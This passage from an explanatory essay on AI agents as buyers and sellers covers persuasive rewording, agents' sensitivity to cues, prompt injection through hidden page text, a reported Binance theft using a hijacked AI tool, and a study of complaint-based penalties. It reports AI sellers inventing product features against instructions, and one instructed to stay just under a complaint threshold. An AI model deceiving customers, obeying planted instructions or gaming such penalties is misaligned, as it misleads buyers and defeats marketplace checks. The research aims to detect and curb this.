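Sellers can also influence AI buyers without lying, by rewording their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues gave an AI model a product's description and its rivals' sales figures, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The product's share of choices rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 points with GPT-4.1. Three quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but a few had a large one, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad.

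In each of these tests, only one seller rewrote its description. If all eight did, their shares of the choices would still add up to 100%, so they could not all gain. Each would still have a reason to keep rewriting, and a seller that refused could lose customers to worse products. The tool market is an example of what this competition can lead to when the descriptions are also untrue.

AI buyers may be easier to nudge than people. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models and 30 people choose between pairs of similar products. Sometimes one product had an added line saying, for instance, that it was a best seller or that experts recommended it. Among the people, the added lines shifted choices by about 10 percentage points, a lower price by 9, a higher rating by 5 and the order of the products by 4. A single one of these cues shifted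 some agents' choices by more than 90 points.

A large shift in an agent's choices is not always a fault. If two products are equally good and the customer has stated no other wishes, an agent should take the cheaper one every time, which will make it look far more sensitive to price than 30 people with different tastes. A shift caused by the order of the products is different, because order gives no information about their quality. An added line about experts might be useful if it were true, but it takes the seller no effort to write, and the agent had only the seller's page to judge it by.

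Most of these shoppers were models from 2024 and 2025. The newer buyers in the tool market, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, took the first item on the list only slightly more often than chance, except when the descriptions gave them no other basis for choosing. That suggests position now matters less to the best agents when sellers' descriptions are informative.

### When outsiders take over an agent

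A seller can also try to command an AI buyer instead of persuading it. An AI agent reads both instructions and information as text and can mistake one for the other. A web page can contain text that a person would not notice, such as white letters on a white background, and an agent may follow it as an instruction. Tang and colleagues distinguish their sellers, which wrote ordinary descriptions, from attackers who plant instructions in the text that agents read. The customer sees only that the agent has bought something and cannot easily tell whether it chose the product or followed instructions planted on the page.

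A hijacker gains more from an agent that can do more on its own. Hijacking an agent that can only recommend products may cost its owner the price of a bad purchase, but if the agent can also approve payments or open a company's files, the company's money and files are at risk too. This is capture from outside, and unlike in the Madagascar scheme, the thief needs no accomplice among the staff.

In late October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. An American cryptocurrency-tracing company said a North Korean unit was probably responsible, according to Scripps News' *North Korean hackers suspected in record $6.3 billion Binance crypto theft* (2026). North Korea denies it. Binance says the hackers used one of Binance's own AI tools, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026).

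AI also played a part in how the attack began. Greig (2026) writes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* that it started in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance's security team found the software and replaced the device, but the hackers had already learned enough about the engineer and colleagues to continue. Binance listed the hijacked AI tool as one of several methods, along with fake job interviews and infected computers, so the company might have lost the money even without it.

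### Can complaints keep AI sellers honest?

A marketplace can check data tools by running them, but it cannot test every claim that a coat is waterproof. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose that when a marketplace cannot test sellers' claims, it should punish sellers according to customers' complaints.

They first showed that AI sellers competing for customers invented product features at rates of 63% to 80%, depending on the model, even when instructed to list only features their products really had. None of six wordings of this instruction solved the problem across models. A warning that false claims lead to complaints and a penalty helped most, but it worked on only two of the four models.

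However, the sellers were under unusually strong pressure to lie. One version of their instructions made beating competitors their "ONLY objective", and another told them to ignore generic disclaimers. This may explain why a request for honesty failed here but worked in the tool market, where the sellers' goal was only to be chosen more often. Yang and colleagues also used older models (Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash).

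#### How the penalty works

The marketplace gives each seller a reputation *r* between 0 and 1, which customers see as a rating of up to five stars. A better rating brings more sales. After each round of sales, the reputation recovers a little and then falls by

*c* · (1 + *λr*) · max(0, *D* − *τ*)

Here *D* is the share of customers who complain, and *c* sets how harsh the penalty is overall. Some satisfied customers complain by mistake, so the marketplace forgives complaints up to a threshold *τ*, which it sets slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints. It can estimate that rate from the sellers with the fewest complaints, as long as most sellers are close to honest.

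The factor 1 + *λr* makes the penalty heavier for sellers with a good reputation. Customers check a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same lie leads to fewer complaints. Yang and colleagues use a *λ* of about 3.6 and a *τ* of about 0.075. They derive *λ* by assuming that a misled customer of the least trusted seller is 4.6 times as likely to complain as a misled customer of the most trusted one.

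Suppose *c* is 1 and 5% of satisfied customers complain by mistake.

| Seller | Rating before | Customers who complain | Penalty | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 4.5 stars (*r* = 0.9) | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Dishonest | 4.5 stars (*r* = 0.9) | 17.5% | 4.24 × 0.10 = 0.424 | 2.1 |
| Dishonest | 2 stars (*r* = 0.4) | 17.5% | 2.44 × 0.10 = 0.244 | 1.2 |

Without the threshold, the honest seller would also lose about one star each round, before any recovery, because the 5% of mistaken complaints would count in full.

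#### What it achieved in simulation

Yang and colleagues tested the penalty in simulated markets of 30 sellers, with products from the catalogues of 3,350 real brands. Honest sellers kept all of their sales under the new penalty, compared with 91% under a harsh flat penalty and 96% under three established methods that have no such threshold. With each of the four models, the new penalty gave the best result of all the methods when both misled customers and honest sellers' losses were counted.

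The penalty alone barely changed what the AI sellers wrote. They cut back on invented features only when the software also added a note after each fall in their rating. The note said that the score and sales had fallen after the seller's last change and that the seller should reverse it, but did not mention honesty. When the note stayed in the seller's memory, invented features fell by about 60 percentage points for the two models that had lied the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. In a real marketplace, the vendor would usually control the seller's software and might not want the note. The penalty would still protect some customers, because a seller that kept lying would lose its rating and most of its sales.

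The researchers also tried to beat their own system. They told an AI seller that the marketplace forgives a small rate of complaints and instructed it to stay just below the limit. It misjudged the limit, invented 47% to 77% of the features it added, and lost its reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly could hide some lies, and the amount depends on how many misled customers complain. With 5% mistaken complaints and a threshold of 7.5%, the largest share of customers a seller can mislead without any penalty is

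0.025 / (*p* − 0.05)

where *p* is the chance that a misled customer complains. If *p* is 55%, the seller can mislead 5% of its customers for free. If *p* is 10%, it can mislead half of them, and at 7.5% it can mislead them all.

These results all come from a simulation in which the researchers set how often customers complain and how much a bad rating hurts sales. Nobody has tried the penalty in a working marketplace, and the simulation did not include sellers who cooperate or rivals who file false complaints, an obvious way to attack the penalty system. In the example, a rival who raised the honest seller's complaint rate from 5% to 15% would lower that seller's rating by about 1.6 stars, and the extra weight on good reputations would make the most trusted sellers the best targets. A marketplace could accept complaints only from confirmed buyers, but the trade in refunded reviews shows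 that such buyers are cheap to hire.

The penalty is least useful for credence goods. A customer who buys a "waterproof" coat that leaks finds out in the first heavy rain and may complain. A car owner whose garage replaces a sound cooler does not find out, so the garage's penalty is zero however many sound coolers it replaces.
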